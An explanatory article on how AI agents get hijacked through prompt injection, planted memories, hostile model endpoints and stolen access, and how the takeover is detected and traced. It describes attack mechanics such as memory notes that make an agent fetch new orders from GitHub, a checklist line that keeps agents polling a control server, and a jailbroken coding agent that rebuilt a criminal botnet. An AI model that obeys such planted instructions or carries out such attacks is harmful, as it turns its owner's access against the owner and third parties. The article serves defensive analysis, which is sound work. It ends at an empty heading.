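# Hijacked AI agents: how they are detected, quarantined and traced to their owners

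## How an AI agent takes instructions, and from whom

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, memory and credentials, so it can take actions as well as answer questions. When a customer asks about a late refund, an agent can open the account and pay the refund instead of just explaining the policy, as a chatbot would. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) defines agents as systems that plan and execute interactions in open-ended environments, such as making phone calls or buying goods online.

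A stranger can sometimes take over an AI agent just by writing something that it will later read. The agent's code and passwords stay the same, and it keeps using its owner's access, but it now works towards someone else's goals. The owner may not notice for some time. Detecting the takeover, isolating the agent and finding its owner all depend on which text reaches the model and who could have written it.

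### One cycle of the loop

An AI agent working as an office assistant at a small firm might read the firm's email, keep a memory file of notes about past work, run a scheduled check every 30 minutes, and send messages and files. Real products are similar. For example, OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people run on their own machines, wakes its agent every 30 minutes by default (every hour with some kinds of login), and one sample checklist in its documentation includes checking for urgent unread email.

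Suppose the timer fires at 10:30.

1. The software around the model, which engineers call the harness, assembles a prompt: one long text containing standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, the memory file, the conversation so far and a short message asking for the inbox check.
2. The harness sends the prompt to the company that hosts the model. The model returns either a finished reply or a request to use a tool. Here it requests the unread email.
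3. The harness carries out the request with the firm's own login and appends the result, meaning the full text of the emails, to the prompt.
4. The longer prompt goes back to the model. One email comes from a client who wants another copy of the March invoice, so the model requests that file, and then requests that the harness send it.
5. The cycle repeats until the model returns a reply with no tool request in it.

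*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this cycle for OpenAI's coding agent Codex, and Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes nearly the same cycle for Claude Code.

The model only produces text, and the harness acts on that text, for example by opening a mailbox or sending a file. Whoever runs the agent can therefore intervene before the harness acts. Anthropic's software lets a developer check each tool call before it runs and refuse it, and the model then receives a rejection message instead of a result.

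Within a session the prompt mostly grows. Codex sends the whole conversation again with every request, so an email that the assistant read in its first step is still in front of the model at its fortieth. When the text nears the model's size limit, the harness replaces the older part with a summary, and Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in the conversation may not survive this. A user who said at nine o'clock "never send files outside the firm" may find the rule gone by noon. (Anthropic's advice is to keep lasting rules in a configuration file, which the harness loads afresh with each request.)

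Much of this happens with nobody watching. OpenClaw delivers the scheduled prompt as a user message, although no user typed it. If the model replies that nothing needs attention, the software drops the reply and the chat window hides the exchange, though the underlying transcript can still contain it. With a check every half hour, there are 48 runs a day that the office manager doesn't have to look at.

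### Where the text comes from

By the time the model produces its next request, the prompt holds the work of many authors.

| Text that reaches the model | In the office assistant | Who can write to it |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | General rules of conduct | The maker of the agent software, whoever deploys it, and the company hosting the model |
| Tool descriptions | What "send file" does and needs | Whoever deploys the agent, and the providers of any outside tools it connects to |
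| Configuration files | Working instructions, the half-hourly checklist | Whoever deploys the agent, the firm's staff, and often the agent itself |
| The user's task | "Send the client the March invoice" | The user, or a timer |
| Memory | Notes on clients and earlier jobs | The agent, drawing on anything it has read, and anyone with access to the disk |
| Tool results | Emails, attachments, web pages | Anyone who can send an email or publish a page |
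| Messages from other agents | A summary from a research agent | The other agent and, through it, the authors of whatever that agent read |

Some of these rows are less secure than they look. Codex can take tools from outside services through a common standard called MCP, and Bolin notes that such a service can change its list of tools mid-conversation. Memory and configuration are even less secure. According to OpenClaw's *System prompt*, the software places the agent's instruction files, checklist and memory file in the prompt on every turn, with few exceptions. These are ordinary files, and the agent can rewrite the checklist if someone asks it to. An instruction that arrives by email can therefore return in a later session as part of the agent's own notes. This is a simple form of persistence, which means that a takeover outlasts the session in which it began.

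Messages from other agents obscure their origins in a different way. When an agent built on Anthropic's software hands a subtask to a helper agent, the main agent receives only the helper's final answer, as a tool result, and not any web page that shaped it.

Vendors rank the sources of an agent's instructions. In Codex, the order of priority is system, developer, user, and then the assistant's own earlier output. OpenAI gives every instruction an authority level and tells the model to follow the higher-level one when two conflict. Anthropic lists the "principals" its model should help as Anthropic itself, the businesses that build on its API, and the end users. Neither the Codex ranking nor Anthropic's list includes the sender of an email. But such a ranking works only if the model can tell who each piece of text came from. OpenClaw acknowledges that the safety rules in its own system prompt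 are "advisory" and enforce nothing.

### Instructions and data in one stream

Prompt injection attacks exploit this weakness. Text from someone with no authority enters the prompt, and the model follows it as if it were a legitimate instruction. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) traces the term to the programmer Simon Willison in September 2022. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user, who types the text into the application. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants it in an email, document or web page, and the user is the victim.

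Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for*. They observed that people had until then assumed that the person prompting the model was its user. They showed that text on a web page, invisible to a human reader, could steer Microsoft's Bing Chat when it read the page. They also warned that a program much like the office assistant, which reads email, has access to personal data and can send email, could leak the data or pass the injected text on to the next victim.

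Programmers have largely solved a similar problem in older software, SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. They send the command and the form's contents separately, so that the database can never execute the contents. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025 by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that no such fix is available for language models. A language model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, without separating commands from data as a database does. David C gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs, where a candidate hides an instruction in the CV to approve it.

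Developers label the parts of a prompt as system text, user text or tool output. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested how those labels affect a model's internal activity. They built probes, small classifiers that read this activity and estimate which source the model has assigned to a passage. They trained the probes on identical web text under different labels, so that the probes could learn only the effect of the label. Then they ran a conversation about gardening through an open-weight model. The model recognised reasoning by its style, and the labels made almost no difference. The probes gave an 85% probability that the model treated the passages of reasoning as its own when the labels were correct, 83% when there were no labels, and 85% when the researchers labelled the entire conversation as user input.

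The same confusion predicted how often attacks succeeded. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the probes measured the least confusion to 70% where they measured the most. In a separate test, though, a plain fake user command hidden in a web page succeeded at most 2% of the time on every model but one. Ye and colleagues think that models resist such attacks mainly because they have memorised familiar ones, which would explain why testers who vary their approach keep succeeding. The models were from the GPT-5 generation or earlier, so I would not apply the percentages to current ones.

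*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves a more general result, that attacks cannot be perfectly prevented in any model that represents instructions and data in the same space without enforced separation, as today's transformers do. The theorem doesn't estimate how often attacks succeed, and it doesn't apply to designs that enforce a separation. Practical assessments agree with it. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) rates delimiters, labels and written warnings as useful engineering that creates no hard security boundary, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes most current approaches as best-effort heuristics.

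The office assistant's job includes acting on requests in email, so even a perfect detector of instructions would not settle which ones it should follow. The client who wanted the March invoice gave an instruction, and the assistant was right to follow it. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) illustrates the problem with pairs of professional-looking emails that differ in one clause, in which the sender asserts authority. Neither email contains the telltale phrases that detectors learn to spot. Two widely used detectors scored 0.43 and 0.59 at telling the paired emails apart, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In such cases, whether a request is proper or an attack depends on whether the sender had any right to make it.

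### The parties, and what each can see

Six parties matter, and in a small deployment one person may fill several of these roles. The owner is the person or organisation entitled to decide what the agent is for. The operator deploys and runs it. The user gives it tasks. The model vendor hosts the model and logs each call against an account. An affected third party is someone else who experiences the effects of the agent's actions. An outsider is anyone with no authority to instruct the agent.

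| Party | In the example | Can see | Usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | The firm | Results, bills, complaints | Individual steps, unless the operator shares its logs |
| Operator | The firm's IT contractor | Prompts, tool calls, files, network traffic | What happens at the receiving end; who really wrote a given text |
| User | The office manager | Their own requests and the replies | Most scheduled checks |
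| Model vendor | The company hosting the model | The text of each model call, its time, session and account | What the tools did, and where the agent runs |
| Affected third party | A client whose file went to a stranger | The message or traffic that reached them | The prompt, the vendor, the account |
| Outsider | The sender of a malicious email | The text they planted, and whatever the agent sends back | Everything else, unless the agent discloses it |

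Most detection starts with the operator, who has the fullest view. Everyone else has only part of the evidence. Those who encounter the agent cannot see the account behind it, and the vendor that holds the account cannot see what the agent did. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) calls this the observability gap and illustrates it with the 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and contained an autonomous attack, while OpenAI separately discovered anomalous activity in one of its own evaluations. It became clear whose agent it was only when the two investigations connected. One proposal for closing the gap is to give agents IDs that others could look up.

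The vendor's logs can also be missing. Chocron and colleagues assume that the vendor keeps logs for some period, but Bolin mentions customers with "zero data retention" agreements, whose data OpenAI does not keep. An agent that runs on its operator's own copy of a model has no outside vendor to keep logs.

### Botnets, command and control, and incident response

Security teams have dealt with hijacked machines for decades, and much of their vocabulary also applies to hijacked AI agents. A botnet is a group of computers that an attacker has infected and controls, typically without the owners' knowledge, for purposes such as sending spam or flooding a website with traffic. Command and control is how the attacker sends orders to those machines and collects the results. In a simple botnet, each machine contacts a server at intervals to ask for work. This makes the botnet vulnerable, because the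 contacts leave a pattern in network traffic and defenders who seize the server can leave the whole network idle.

An attacker can send instructions to a hijacked agent through a control channel, which may be an ordinary web page or mailbox that the agent already reads. Brodt and colleagues divide attacks that begin with prompt injection into seven stages, including both persistence and command and control. They reviewed thirty-six studies and incidents and found that attacks on working products went from involving three of these stages to five within about three years.

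An infected computer usually runs a foreign program that a scanner may find, but the office assistant can go wrong even when all its programs are intact. Its owner also set it up to check in every half hour, which on an ordinary desktop might look like a bot contacting its controller.

Incident response is the organised handling of a break-in. Responders first detect the break-in and find out what it has affected. They then contain it, for instance by disconnecting a machine from the network while preserving its disk. Finally, they recover by removing the cause, restoring clean copies and replacing stolen passwords. Containment comes before cleaning because cleaning destroys evidence. If someone hastily wipes the office assistant's memory file, they may delete the only surviving copy of the sentence that caused the trouble.

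## What counts as a hijacked agent

Suppose the office assistant has sent a client's file to a stranger. An outsider may have planted an instruction in an email, the office manager may have asked for the transfer, the IT contractor may have typed a wrong address into a configuration file, or the model may have sent the file without anyone telling it to. Only the first of these would be a hijacking. The firm needs to know which one happened, because correcting an address fixes the contractor's mistake but doesn't stop an outsider who can write to the inbox again.

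An agent counts as hijacked when three conditions hold together:

1. Someone has legitimate authority over the agent.
2. Instructions from an outsider, who has no such authority, now shape what the agent does.
3. The agent acts with access that its owner granted.

### Checking the conditions one at a time

The evidence of who has authority over an agent is mostly in contracts, account records, and the settings that name who may give it tasks. Checking these takes minutes at a small firm, but longer when one company builds the agent, a second deploys it and a third uses it.

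Authority can extend to people who don't work for the owner, such as the client who asked for the March invoice, because the firm set the assistant up to answer ordinary requests from clients. If the same client asks for a competitor's invoices, the request goes beyond what the firm delegated. An investigator therefore has to consider the request as well as the person who made it. Many owners make this difficult by not writing down the limits. A firm whose only instruction was "handle the inbox" may have to decide what it meant after something has gone wrong.

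Whether an outsider's instructions shaped the agent's behaviour is a question of cause: would the agent have done the same thing without them? An assistant that reads a malicious email and carries on with its work has come under attack, but nobody has hijacked it. Lies don't count as instructions either. If a fraudster writes that a supplier's bank details have changed, and the assistant pays the next bill into the new account, it is still doing the firm's job on the strength of false information. People fall for this fraud too. An instruction gives the agent something else to do. (The line can be thin, since "our details have changed" and "please change our details" may arrive in the same email, and a responder would sensibly investigate both.)

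To check the access, an investigator looks at which credentials the action used and what software used them. An outsider who copies the assistant's mailbox password and logs in from another computer has stolen a credential without hijacking the agent. The distinction affects the repair, because a new password locks out the thief but would not stop a hijacked assistant, which would get the new password from its owner.

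The definition doesn't require harm, malware or altered code. An outsider who gets the assistant to end its emails with a joke has hijacked it, even though the effect is too minor to need an incident response.

### One action or continuing control

Someone who hijacks a lorry takes it and keeps it for a while, and a botnet is worth building only because its machines will keep obeying commands. By analogy, an agent that follows a single planted sentence and then returns to its work has been tricked rather than hijacked. This narrower usage is also practical because it reserves the word "hijacked" for cases that need a full incident response.

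Duration is a poor test of whether an agent has been hijacked. A single action can do all the damage. An assistant that emails the client list to a stranger can't take it back. One injected sentence also stays in the prompt and can keep steering the agent with no further effort from its author. And when a defender first notices something wrong, nobody can tell whether a second instruction is coming.

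One action is therefore enough, regardless of how long the control lasts. Microsoft (2026) made this distinction in a report on companies that plant favourable notes in the memories of AI assistants. It used MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attack techniques against AI systems, and filed the injected prompt under "execution" and the saved memory under "persistence". The distinction affects the clean-up. If the outsider's text exists only in the current prompt, ending the session removes it. If the agent has saved the text to a memory file, someone has to find and delete it. If the agent fetches new instructions from a web page, someone has to cut off that control channel as well.

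A planted note can also lie unused for weeks. Until it changes what the agent does, the note is a compromise that hasn't taken effect, and the agent doesn't meet the second condition. A responder who finds the note before then still has good reason to act.

### The confused deputy

Computer security had the term "confused deputy" for part of this problem long before language models. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Hardy told a "nearly true story" from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, which sold time on its computers.

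Tymshare's customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, and could name a file for its debugging notes. The compiler also kept usage statistics in a protected directory, so the engineers had given it permission to write to files there. The same directory held the billing records. One customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the place for the debugging notes. The operating system confirmed that the compiler had permission to write there, and the compiler overwrote the billing records with the notes.

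The customer could not have overwritten the file directly. The damage happened because the compiler used its own permission on the file the customer had chosen. Hardy wrote that the compiler "serves two masters". It held some authority from the customer and some from Tymshare, and it had no way to keep them apart or to state which one it was using for a given step.

The obvious fixes don't work. A rule against writing debugging notes to the protected directory would also block people who had a right to put them there, and a rule against naming the billing file would leave other sensitive files exposed. Tymshare added a command that let the compiler declare whose authority it was using, but some applications soon needed more than two authorities. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are tokens that both identify a file and grant the right to use it. The customer would give the compiler a capability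 for the debugging file instead of typing a name, so a customer without a capability for the billing file could not direct the compiler to write there.

The office assistant is in much the same position as the compiler. It has the firm's login, and a stranger's email can name the file to send. Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026) applies Hardy's idea to AI agents and recommends capabilities as the remedy. For example, a firm could let the assistant open only the folder of the client whose email it is answering. A request for another client's file would then fail, however persuasive it was. This helps less when the assistant needs wide access, such as to summarize every client's account each month, and also reads strangers' emails during that work.

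Rajani, Garg and Rezk later gave the first formal definition of freedom from confused deputy attacks in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*. Their definition applies to programs written in a small model language. They related it to information-flow integrity, a standard property that limits what untrusted input can influence.

A confused deputy is not necessarily a hijacked agent. Tymshare's customer was an authorised user, not an outsider, and had every right to run the compiler and choose a file for the notes. The customer used the compiler to do something the customer's own rights didn't allow. A modern equivalent is an employee who asks the office assistant for a colleague's salary, which the assistant can look up but the employee can't. The compiler also kept to its usual task and only wrote its notes in the wrong place, whereas an outsider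 can give an agent an entirely different job that takes dozens of steps.

### What people mistake for hijacking

Several other situations look like a hijacked agent, at least to the people on the receiving end.

| Situation | Who instructs the agent | Whose access it uses | Who pays for the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hijacked agent | An outsider, often alongside the owner | The owner's | The owner |
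| User who jailbreaks their own agent | The user | The user's, plus anything the user has stolen | Normally the user |
| Stolen model access | The thief, who runs the agent | The victim's model, with the thief's own tools | The victim |
| Malicious operator | The operator | The operator's, or access that an owner entrusted to the operator | The operator or the owner |
| Misconfigured agent | The owner or operator, by mistake | The owner's | The owner |
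| Misaligned agent | Nobody asked for the action in question | The owner's | The owner |

Hijacked, misconfigured and misaligned agents all use the owner's access at the owner's expense. An investigator therefore cannot tell them apart by checking credential logs or bills, and has to find out where the instructions came from.

**Jailbreaking** a model means using prompts to get it past its safeguards, and users can do this to their own agents. TrendAI's *Six Minutes to Compromise* describes a Russian-speaking criminal, known as "bandcampro", who jailbroke Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent. He typed what he wanted in Russian, and the agent ran a botnet that controlled eight computers in a dental clinic. When security software began to block the botnet's connections, the agent moved the botnet's control server to a new machine in six minutes, fixing errors along the way. TrendAI analysed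 more than 200 session logs from March and April 2026 and found that he wrote 11% of the text and the agent wrote the rest.

Although the clinic's computers had been hijacked, bandcampro's agent had not, because he ran it and wrote its file of standing instructions himself. Much of the case still resembles a takeover. The file presented the work as authorised penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission, to find weaknesses) and told the agent to save any passwords it found. The agent reloaded the file at the start of each session, according to Help Net Security's *Russian cybercriminal used jailbroken Gemini CLI to rebuild botnet infrastructure*. A memory planted by an outsider persists in the same way.

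Google can limit what its model will do, but it doesn't decide what a customer's agent is for, so bandcampro did not usurp Google's authority over the agent. The agent still refused some requests, including one for a self-spreading "agent-bomb" that would infect as many machines as possible. A customer who gets around a vendor's limits has misused the product, and the vendor can close the account, but there is no unsuspecting owner to warn.

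**Stolen model access** causes more confusion, partly because the press also calls it hijacking. In the summer of 2026, researchers at the security firm Symantec caught an attacker's agent with a honeypot, a decoy built to study attackers, which posed as an unprotected AI model. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* reports that the attackers took it for a real model and sent it their agent's whole working prompt. The prompt defined about 74 tools for tasks such as scanning the internet for targets, dumping databases and controlling a botnet, and it allowed up to 100,000 steps without human approval. Infosecurity Magazine reported in October, when Symantec published its findings, that the decoy did not run the attackers' tools.

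In the case covered by TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet*, the captured prompt suggests that the attackers already had an agent, with its own instructions and tools, and needed only a model to run it. They looked for models that strangers had left open to the internet, or used stolen keys to paid accounts. The stranger's model would then plan the attack at the stranger's expense, while the attackers stayed anonymous and avoided account bans. They also looked for MCP servers, which could let them use a victim's tools as well, but the agent giving the orders would still be their own. TechRadar instead presented the attackers' agent as one that recruits other people's agents, and invited readers to imagine their own job-hunting agent mining cryptocurrency for a stranger. The article notes that Symantec gave no figure for successful compromises.

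Security firms call this practice LLMjacking. Sysdig, which says it coined the word in May 2024, defines it as using stolen cloud credentials to reach a victim's paid AI models, according to IT Brew's *What is LLMjacking, and why should IT pros care?*. The first thieves Sysdig observed wanted free use of a model, and it later found them trading access on underground marketplaces. The bills can grow fast. Shivam's *Attackers are hijacking company AI, using stolen access to run up bills* describes a May 2026 case in which a thief sent nearly 200,000 requests through a company's account in two minutes, many of them apparently from the thief's own customers.

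More recently, attackers have used open models to run attack tools. In March 2026, Zenity Labs recorded someone connecting to an exposed model server and sending it definitions for 150 tools from an open-source hacking kit. Finding such servers is easy to automate. In *How many states are there in the United States?*, Stevens (2026) describes seeing that question repeatedly in his honeypot logs. He concluded that the senders were looking for open models, "Not necessarily to exploit them, but to use them".

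A victim of LLMjacking can stop it by closing the open server or replacing the key. The victim has no agent to quarantine. The theft can still mislead anyone who tries to trace the attack, because a vendor's records will link the model calls to the victim's account.

**Malicious operators.** Symantec's attackers also fit this description, since they ran an agent built for crime. The case is harder when the operator works for someone else. If a firm's IT contractor secretly sets the office assistant to copy client files to a private address, the firm has lost control of its agent, but the person who took control was authorized to configure it. The contractor also keeps the logs, so the firm can't rely on them to find out what happened.

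**Misconfiguration and misalignment.** A misconfigured agent follows wrong instructions from its owner or operator, as with the mistyped address. Misconfiguration can also make a hijacking possible, for instance when a contractor gives the assistant access to every client's files and lets it act on any email. A misaligned agent pursues a goal nobody gave it. From outside, it can be impossible to tell such an agent from an attacker's, as the Hugging Face intrusion showed.

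### The AI tool in the Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, thieves took about $6.34 billion in digital assets from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI attributed the theft to a North Korean group called TraderTraitor. An AI tool played a part in it, but the public evidence doesn't settle whether anyone hijacked an agent.

The attackers began in June, according to Help Net Security's *Fake job interview opened the door to $6.34 billion Binance heist* (2026), which quotes Binance's incident report. An engineer looking for an AI coding tool installed a tampered copy of Homebrew, a program for installing software on Macs. Binance replaced his computer and reset his credentials, but the attackers had already learned his role and his colleagues' names. In September they invited a second employee to a fake job interview and got him to run malicious code on a company computer. On 20 October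 they used that computer and an internal AI tool to gain control of two more engineers' devices, according to The Block. On one of those devices they found a token that let them deploy software. Nine days later they used stolen credentials to launch the theft.

Binance lists "compromised internal AI tooling" among the attackers' techniques, and The National's *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (2026) quotes the company as saying this step served "as a springboard". The quoted passages don't identify the tool or show how it gave the attackers control of the other devices, and at least three explanations fit.

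The attackers may have typed requests into the tool from the infected computer, under the employee's login. If the tool was an agent and carried out the requests, all three conditions hold: the attackers had no authority, their instructions shaped what the tool did, and it used Binance's access. This would be a hijacking even if no email or web page contained hidden text. A filter that looks for injected instructions in documents would have missed it, because the requests would have come through an authorised user's account.

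They may instead have planted instructions in something the tool read when other engineers used it, a more familiar kind of prompt injection. Or they may have exploited a software fault or used the tool's stored credentials without any model following their instructions, in which case the AI tool was like any other badly protected program. ITPro's *Fake interviews, compromised laptops, and dodgy software packages* refers to a "flaw" in the tool, which would favour this third explanation, but none of the passages it quotes from Binance mentions one.

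Ori Segal, the chief executive of the security company Cybore, considered the use of the victim's own AI tool the new element of the attack. UA.News' *Expert says Binance's internal AI was used in hack* reports that Segal thought the other steps, such as the fake recruiter and the overly broad deployment permissions, needed no language model. Segal's view and Binance's decision to rebuild its internal AI tools and their access controls are both compatible with all three explanations. To decide between them, an investigator would need the tool's records from 20 October, showing what requests it received, from which accounts, and what it did in response.

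### Planted memories

Microsoft's February 2026 report describes instructions that users send to their AI assistants without realizing it. Many websites now have a "Summarize with AI" button, which opens the visitor's AI assistant with a prompt already filled in. Microsoft found buttons whose prompts also told the assistant to remember the company behind the site as a trusted source, or to recommend it first. In 60 days of looking at AI-related links in email traffic, its researchers found 50 distinct prompts of this kind from 31 companies, all of them real businesses and one a security vendor. Software for adding such buttons was freely available.

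The assistant receives this text as the user's own message because the user clicked the button, so a ranking of instructions by source would give it the user's full authority. But the user agreed only to a summary. The company wrote the rest of the prompt and counted on the user not reading it. The first condition depends on whether someone with authority knowingly gave the instruction, and nobody did in this case.

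It is harder to tell whether the assistant does anything with the user's access. Microsoft compares the practice to adware, software that gets onto a computer without its user's informed consent and keeps showing advertisements. The comparison seems about right for an assistant that only answers questions. Saving the note is an unauthorised change to the user's memory settings, but after that the assistant only gives worse advice. In Microsoft's example, a finance chief asks for help choosing a cloud supplier and commits millions to a contract after getting a recommendation skewed by a note that was saved through a forgotten click. The finance chief still makes the decision. If an agent with a company credit card placed the order because of the note, it would clearly meet all three conditions.

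Microsoft counted attempts, so its figures don't show how many assistants saved the notes or later acted on them. The success of these attempts varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases Microsoft could no longer reproduce behaviour that others had reported.

### A hostile model endpoint

An outsider can also take control of an agent by supplying its model. To avoid paying for a model, a developer may connect a coding agent to a "free" endpoint, an internet address that offers access to one. Whoever runs the endpoint can read every prompt the agent sends and write every reply. Since the harness carries out the tool requests in those replies, the endpoint's operator can control the agent directly, without hiding instructions in a document and hoping that a model follows them.

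Another honeypot provided evidence that people take this risk. In *SANS Stormcast Tuesday, September 1st, 2026*, Ullrich (2026) described a decoy built by a colleague at the SANS Internet Storm Center, which monitors attacks on the internet. The decoy appeared to offer a few unremarkable models. After strangers discovered it, other people began to connect and ask for models it had never advertised. Ullrich's explanation is that someone had found the decoy and passed it off to clients as access to a leading model. One visitor was a real coding agent in the middle of a session. According to OffSeq's *The Coding-Agent Trap*, its requests included the session's history, the output of file operations, the developer's working directories and a list of the tools on the developer's machine.

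The decoy triggered no tool use, so nobody hijacked that agent. Its owner had, however, exposed private data and given a stranger the means to take over. If the stranger had replied with a request to run a command and the harness had run it, the agent would have met all three conditions. A reputable model vendor has the same technical power over every agent that calls its models, but the owner has chosen that vendor and agreed to terms with it. In this case, nobody had agreed to let an unknown person pose as the vendor.

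This reverses the usual danger of LLMjacking, because it puts the model's user at risk instead of its owner. Symantec's attackers wanted to run their agent on a stranger's model, and any stranger whose model they used could have sent commands back to the agent. A developer who buys cheap access from a thief runs the same risk, since the thief, or whoever controls the server behind the offer, may not care whether the model is trustworthy.

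### An agent that serves owner and outsider at once

A competent hijacker has good reason to leave an agent's normal work alone. Suppose an email has persuaded an office assistant to send an outsider a copy of every invoice. The assistant still answers clients promptly and files their documents, so the office manager is happy with it, but it meets all three conditions each time it sends a copy. Investigators therefore have to judge individual actions, and an owner's satisfaction with an agent's work is weak evidence that nobody has hijacked it.

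An action can serve both a firm and an outsider who is trying to influence its assistant. For example, a firm asks its assistant to order printer paper, but an outsider has planted an instruction to favour a particular supplier, which delivers the paper at a fair price. If the assistant would have picked that supplier anyway, the purchase was the firm's own. If the instruction changed the choice, the outsider was steering the firm's spending, even though the firm got what it asked for and lost no money. The order, payment and delivery would look the same in both cases, so an investigator would need to compare what the assistant does with and without the instruction.

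## How outsiders keep control, and the traces this leaves

An instruction planted only in the current prompt stops working when the session ends, and its author can't revise it. An outsider who wants lasting control needs persistence, meaning a way for instructions to survive between sessions, and a control channel for sending new orders or receiving results. Both leave traces, although some of the traces that exposed botnets are much less useful with hijacked agents.

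### Commands and sentences

Conventional malware typically polls a server for commands in a fixed format, as the machines in a botnet do. Risky Bulletin's *Meta's AI joins Anthropic and OpenAI in the hacky-hacky* mentions a simple example from August 2026. More than 20 models of router from the Chinese company Zbtlink contacted the same domain every 35 seconds, or about 2,500 times a day. If the domain answered with the right code, whoever ran it got a command line on the router. (The company called this a remote support feature and suspended sales.)

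The orders sent to an AI agent can be ordinary sentences, which the model interprets. According to Brodt and colleagues, the security researcher Johann Rehberger built the first control channel of this kind in October 2024. Embrace The Red's *AI Domination* describes how he got ChatGPT to save a note in its long-term memory while it was reading a web page. The note was an order to keep checking GitHub, a site where programmers share code and discuss faults, and to follow the instructions it found there. Rehberger could then redirect ChatGPT by posting a new message. His later messages got it to change the user's name in its memory and generate a picture based on what it remembered.

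Police could hardly have shut this channel down by seizing the server, since it belonged to GitHub. But GitHub could have deleted the messages, which would have left every ChatGPT account carrying the note without new orders. The messages were also in plain English, so anyone who found them could have read what the outsider wanted, which is rarely so easy with conventional malware.

### The promptware kill chain

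Brodt and colleagues use the word "promptware" for prompts that behave like malware. Their seven stages, the "promptware kill chain", adapt the cyber kill chain, a model of computer intrusions that the defence company Lockheed Martin published in 2011. In the office assistant, the stages would look like this:

1. Initial access: an outsider's text enters the prompt, perhaps in an email.
2. Privilege escalation: the text gets the model to do something it would normally refuse. An attacker can skip this if the request looks like everyday office work.
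3. Reconnaissance: the assistant works out which files, tools and contacts it can reach. Human intruders do this before they break in, but here the hijacked model does it afterwards.
4. Persistence: the instruction gets into something that the assistant will read again.
5. Command and control: the assistant fetches new instructions from a place where the outsider can write.
6. Lateral movement: the assistant passes the instruction on, for instance in an email that a client's own agent will read.
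7. Actions on objective: the assistant does what the outsider wanted all along, such as sending out client files.

Attackers can skip stages, merge them or run several at once. The only fixed order, according to Brodt and colleagues, is that persistence must come before command and control, which also requires an agent that fetches text from the internet.

An attacker's instructions can persist in the mailbox or in the assistant's long-term memory. A malicious email left in the mailbox affects the assistant only when it opens that email again, perhaps during a related search, while a line in long-term memory returns in every session, whatever the task. A responder who checks only the memory file would miss the email.

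The 36 studies and incidents in the review date from February 2023 to January 2026. The paper calls them prominent but gives no rule for choosing them, and most are demonstrations by security researchers on real products. The counts therefore show what attackers could do and what researchers have been trying, but not how often criminals do the same.

| Feature | Cases out of 36 |
|---|---|
| Any persistence | 17 |
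| Instruction waits in emails, documents or similar material | 9 |
| Instruction sits in the application's long-term memory | 6 |
| Instruction persists in a code repository | 1 |
| Instruction persists only within an open session | 1 |
| Lateral movement | 11 |
| Command and control through prompts alone | 2 |

(One passage in the paper implies 18 cases of persistence instead of 17.) Reprompt, a January 2026 attack on Microsoft Copilot, is the only case besides Rehberger's work on ChatGPT with a control channel made of prompts. Copilot repeatedly fetched new prompts from the attacker's server during one session. Brodt and colleagues count this as persistence, but it would not outlast the session. A long session may still give an outsider enough time. On a stricter definition, Reprompt had no persistence and would be an exception to their rule that command and control depends on persistence.

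The count is probably low partly because many attackers don't need a control channel. If an email can carry the whole plan, they don't have to send more orders. Attackers who can get an agent to run code can also use conventional malware. In two of the cases, one against Anthropic's computer-use agent and one against the coding agent Devin, injected text led the agent to run malware that set up its own connection. Ordinary security software has a better chance of catching that connection, but a responder who only cleaned the agent's memory would leave the malware running.

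Research on defences has concentrated on the entry point. Brodt and colleagues found only three kinds of countermeasure that address command and control, and none against reconnaissance. A more recent survey of injection techniques, *SoK* (2026), maps the kill chain's stages but excludes both persistence and command and control from its scope.

### Agent Commander

In March 2026 Rehberger extended the idea to agents that people run on their own machines. Embrace The Red's *Agent Commander* describes a server that hijacked agents contact for new tasks, which are written in ordinary language. He got OpenClaw and two similar agents, Kimi Claw and NanoClaw, to join it. OpenClaw joined after receiving an email, Kimi Claw after analysing a document, and NanoClaw after visiting a website. The email worked without anyone clicking on it.

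Scheduled check-ins kept the agents under outside control. One line added to OpenClaw's checklist made it contact Rehberger's server at every half-hourly check. NanoClaw has no such check, so the injected text made it create a scheduled task instead. OpenClaw can suppress routine replies, so its user saw little of this activity.

Rehberger could then ask for a result and let the agent choose the steps. When he asked OpenClaw to open an Outlook inbox, take a screenshot and upload it, it did. An operator looking for a familiar sequence of malicious commands might not find one, because the agent may choose different steps each time.

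The agents didn't obey reliably, though. One OpenClaw agent identified the added line while summarising the day's notes into a memory file, some time after it was added. Another followed the scheduled instructions for a while and then ignored them entirely. Sometimes an agent carried out only part of the instructions it received. Rehberger doesn't report how many attempts he made, so his account doesn't show how often each of these happened.

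An agent that only partly follows an outsider's instructions can leave evidence for a defender. If it collects files but never uploads them, the copies remain, and if it notices a strange instruction, it may mention it in its notes, which the operator can read. An agent that stops showing suspicious behavior can still be compromised, because the outsider's line remains in the checklist and the agent may follow it again after the operator switches to another model.

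Claude Opus 4.6, one of Anthropic's stronger models at the time, caught more of the attacks, but Rehberger eventually found reliable ways past it. Many owners save money by running the half-hourly check on a cheaper model. Rehberger advises against this because weaker models are easier to steer, and he suggests checking less often instead. An hourly check would halve the number of runs and let the office assistant keep the better model.

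### What a defender can observe

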